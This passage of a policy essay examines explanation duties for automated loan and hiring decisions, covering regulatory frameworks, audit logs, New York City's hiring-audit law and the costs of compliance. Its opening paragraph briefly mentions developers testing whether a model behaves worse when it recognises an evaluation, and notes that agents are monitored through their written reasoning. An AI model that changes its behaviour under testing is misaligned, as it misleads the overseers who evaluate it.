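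Developers have started to use such methods in safety assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic supplemented its behavioural tests by examining internal signals associated with recognising a test and changing them to see whether the model behaved worse. OpenAI writes in its November study that monitoring could draw on a model's internal activity but has so far also relied on written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that monitoring this reasoning "has no good substitute now".

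None of the three frameworks makes a model's release depend on an inspection of its internals. NIST's profile comes closest, since its suggested methods include analysing the numbers a model uses to represent text. Leaving out that requirement seems right for now. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the typical way to monitor an agent is to have another model review its actions and the reasoning text it writes. If a regulator demanded an internal explanation for each refusal, the lender would probably send a technical report that nobody could verify.

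### Whether logs and tests are enough

Afroogh and colleagues argue against trying to explain opaque models to their users. They distinguish trust, which is confidence based on understanding or familiarity, from reliance, which is based on consistent performance that someone can verify. Under their proposal, qualified experts would test a system against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it did well. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. People rely on many things they cannot explain, and most jurors in the British study chose an accurate medical system over one that gave reasons.

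The practical case for keeping records of what agents do is strong. If an agent deletes a customer's file, its owner needs to know what it did, when, with whose permission and how to undo it. A log can provide this information even if the agent's written reasoning is false. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the refused loan, this chain could show that the agent had read another person's bank statement, which would give the applicant better grounds for complaint than most explanations would.

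But a log records what happened, not why. It can show that the agent read the covering letter before refusing the loan, but not whether the letter affected the decision. A high average score in testing does not identify the applicants the system got wrong. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs something specific to dispute. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) likewise argue that gains in capability must not make AI systems harder to scrutinise, because accountability depends on that scrutiny.

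The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different people. An owner deciding whether to use an agent can rely mainly on tests, and an investigator can rely mainly on logs. The lender still owes the applicant reasons, and can choose a system that makes it possible to give true ones.

The lender can test the letter as an auditor would. If the letter says that a regular income and a clean payment record would have led to approval, the lender can add evidence of both to the file and run it through the model many times, because the output varies. If 95 of 100 runs end in approval, the sentence is a fair description of the model. If only 55 do, the sentence predicts the outcome little better than a coin toss, and the decision itself is close to random. The result might also depend on how the lender words the new evidence.

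A more reliable design uses the language model only to read the documents and fill in R and P, and the points score makes the decision. The letter can then state what the model found, "no regular income and no clean payment record", and what would have changed the result. Both parts are easy to check. The applicant can compare the findings with the original documents, and an auditor can measure how often the model misreads them. This design follows Rudin's preference for interpretable models and resembles Leonelli's proposal that experts define the relevant facts in advance.

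The lender loses some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. A payment record with only two values cannot show a newcomer's clean history in another country, although a language model could read about it in the covering letter. The lender could add a third value, "no local record", and have the model send files with that value to a loan officer with the relevant passages marked. The officer would then decide and have to give reasons.

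## What happens when organisations apply the frameworks

An organisation that tries to follow these frameworks must first work out how each one defines an explanation. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, examined how clearly official documents define it. They gathered policy papers, reports, laws and technical standards from the websites of governments and official bodies in the EU, the US and the UK. They selected documents from 2018 onwards by relevance and availability, used the latest version of each, and excluded passages about people justifying business conduct to one another. They list 32 documents, not counting technical standards, including the GDPR, NIST's four principles and the British guidance.

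They sorted the contents by theme, including related ones such as transparency and trustworthiness, and compared the results with research on explainable AI. They do not describe a coding scheme or count how many documents share each fault, so their findings are expert judgements that another team might not reproduce exactly.

Nannini and colleagues' main finding is that policies often rest on "coarse notions" of explanation. Most of the documents do not make clear which systems they cover, what an explanation is or what purpose it serves. Many refer to "end-users" without saying who they are. In the loan example, the end-user could be the loan officer who operates the model or the applicant who receives the letter. Nannini and colleagues warn that a provider with little interest in explaining its system can then choose the easiest method, or describe the system vaguely without telling people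 how to improve their position.

Part of the review is out of date because it covers a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people no clear right to an explanation. Article 86 has since added one. Later texts also match some of the review's four recommendations, although that does not show that the review prompted them.

| Recommendation | Later development | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
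| Define the terms, the systems and the recipients | ISO and IEC published a definition of explainability in 2025 | A definition that laws and standards share |
| Be flexible about methods but specific enough to enforce | The CJEU ruled in 2025 that explanations must cover what the controller "actually applied" | A legal test for faithfulness |
| Direct research towards the needs of policy | Researchers have matched explanation methods to legal duties | Tests of those matches on real systems |
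| Prepare for generative AI | NIST and Singapore have published guidance on it | Binding rules on whether a model's written reasons are faithful |

### What people need and what organisations report

Even a precise definition would have to allow for the different needs of developers, auditors and affected people. The user studies that Nannini and colleagues reviewed found that people rely on a narrow set of explanations, misread some of them and accept the numbers too readily.

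There is little evidence on how organisations handle these competing needs. *AI governance*, by Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, reviewed 68 articles published up to 2021 on how organisations govern AI. Sixty-one were conceptual, four were literature reviews and only three were empirical. *Bridging the Gap*, a master's dissertation by Lee (2026), reviewed 38 studies and concluded that organisations need enforceable accountability, practical controls and continuous adaptation. This conclusion is sensible, but too general to help a lender choose a procedure.

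The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and benefits, collects survey figures on practice in Britain. About half of the organisations that automate decisions named unclear regulation as a challenge in 2024. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the ICO's discussions with employers about recruitment tools suggest that such reports can overstate human involvement.

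Documentation has a similar gap between advice and use. *A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence* (Königstorfer, 2024) examined 38 papers that proposed ways to document AI systems. The proposals cover training data and model design fairly well, but few deal with how an organisation detects errors and limits harm. A company may have to combine several guidelines to meet one legal requirement, and it is unclear how to do so to a regulator's satisfaction. Neither auditors nor governance experts had evaluated any of the proposals. A lender could therefore fill in every form carefully and find out only during an inspection that its documentation was inadequate.

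### New York City's hiring law

Researchers have studied one disclosure law, New York City's Local Law 144, in much more detail. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), but it need not include a candidate's score. The law does not require employers to explain why they rejected someone, so it provides only indirect evidence about explanation duties.

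The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as job seekers would. The students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

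The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no automated tool, decided that theirs fell outside the law, or sent notices by email. Others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private because a poor result could attract a discrimination claim. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The missing audits also make the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios the researchers found were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

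By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The law requires an audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose that, in the example above, 25 more people had applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool had rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 125 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If it had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed the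 same mix as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

The city's enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, yet three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency has since agreed to improve how it handles complaints and, where appropriate, to ask for demonstrations of the tools.

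Its resources have also grown. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Repeating the 391-employer count would show whether the added resources have changed what employers publish.

The New York record and the British surveys suggest that a framework may fit an organisation badly for three separate reasons: its text is too vague to act on, it assigns duties to a party that lacks the necessary information, or its procedures suit only large firms. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

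### Text too vague to act on

Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city tried to clarify this phrase in rules issued in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment. The rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

This is more precise, but it also shows employers how to avoid being covered by the law. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 40% to an interview and 20% to a CV. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the employer can argue that it needs no audit. If the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score, it would need an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical software and have different duties because they describe their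 internal procedures differently.

The city's formula for the impact ratio had mixed success too. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A reference case prescribed for loan explanations would also need a careful definition, because auditors could disagree about who counts as an applicant near the pass mark.

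British law has the same problem with scope. In 2024 only 1% of businesses that handled digital personal data reported making automated decisions. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person remains involved. Some of those descriptions are probably accurate, but the 1% figure may leave out organisations that overestimate how much their staff are involved.

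A public register can help researchers by putting disclosures in one place. British central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and by November 2025 their register listed more than 100 systems. By contrast, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching websites and found that some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. But a register does not show which tools a department wrongly left off, and the British one typically omits how many cases each tool handles.

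### Duties without the information

Employers in New York mostly lease their hiring tools. The city can regulate the employers, but many of the software companies are based elsewhere, so the employer has to obtain the audit. It often cannot see the model or its training data, and the auditor it hires may not see them either. A lender that buys a scoring model has the same difficulty explaining a refusal.

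The city's rules let several employers pool their data for an audit of the same tool, which makes an audit possible for an employer with few applicants. Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used data from real applications, whether pooled or not. But pooling can hide what happens at one company if, for example, two employers use the same tool but set different pass marks.

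| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Small | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The small employer could publish a ratio of 0.94, although its own is 0.40. Readers of the real audits often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the report. Several employers' reports on tools from HireVue, a hiring software vendor, appeared to repeat results from the same analysis.

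Pooling has therefore helped employers comply more than it has helped applicants learn about a particular employer. A software company that tested its loan explanations on applicants pooled from all its customers could similarly miss errors, for example if one lender had far more newcomers than the others. The company would need to report results for each lender.

The more direct remedy is to make the software company share what it knows. From January 2027, Colorado will require this for its notices, and the AI Act's duty to give deployers instructions starts in December 2027. It is too early to measure either rule's effect.

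### Procedures sized for large firms

The ICO has estimated the cost of reading its draft guidance on automated decisions. The draft is 14,184 words long, and the ICO expects a manager to read it at 75 words a minute because the text is fairly difficult. Reading it would take 3 hours and 10 minutes and cost about £111 in wages and overheads. The ICO thinks 44,000 British businesses automate decisions. If one manager at each business read the draft once, the total cost would be about £4.9 million.

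Reading the draft costs a single firm little, but the cost is the same however few decisions the firm makes. A lender with 50 applications a year would spend £2.22 per application on reading, while one with 50,000 would spend about a fifth of a penny. Even if 20 people at the larger lender read the draft, the cost would be less than 5p per application. The small lender may also have no compliance specialist, in which case its owner would have to read it.

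The ICO's estimate does not cover the 2020 guidance on explaining decisions, which is much longer. If its roughly 130 pages averaged 350 words each, reading it once at the same speed would take about ten hours and cost nearly £360.

Applying guidance probably costs far more than reading it. The ICO lists updating policies and contracts, checking suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering requests, but doesn't estimate the cost of any of them. It attributes most of these costs to the legislation. It counts a saving of £4.7 million a year in legal fees as a benefit of the guidance, but in a footnote attributes that saving to the legislation too. The ICO's assessment therefore gives a useful estimate of the cost of reading the guidance, but little evidence on whether the guidance is worth its full cost to a small firm.

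For its guidance, the ICO considered defining the stages of automation and commissioning a review of technical measures that could support compliance. It expected this more detailed option to give people the strongest protection, but rejected it partly because it judged that smaller organisations might struggle to carry out the technical recommendations. The version it chose clarifies the main legal concepts without that review, so a small lender has less to read but must find out for itself which tools would help it comply.

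Regulators have tried shorter guidance and lighter requirements. The ICO summarised its 2020 guidance after organisations complained about its length, and bank supervisors expect less of small banks. These measures save work, but someone refused a loan needs the same information from a small lender as from a large one.

Software that writes documentation could reduce the work, but organisations would still have the same duty to document. Königstorfer cites a laboratory study from 2021 in which a tool fully automated 45% of documentation tasks and left only minor corrections for another 41%. If all the tasks took equal time, a job of 100 hours would shrink to 14 hours plus the corrections. Königstorfer found no evaluation of such tools in practice and warns that language models can invent plausible details, so someone still has to check the result. Software could easily record which version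 of the lending model refused an applicant, but a person who knew the business would still have to explain why the model treats newcomers like people who have missed payments.
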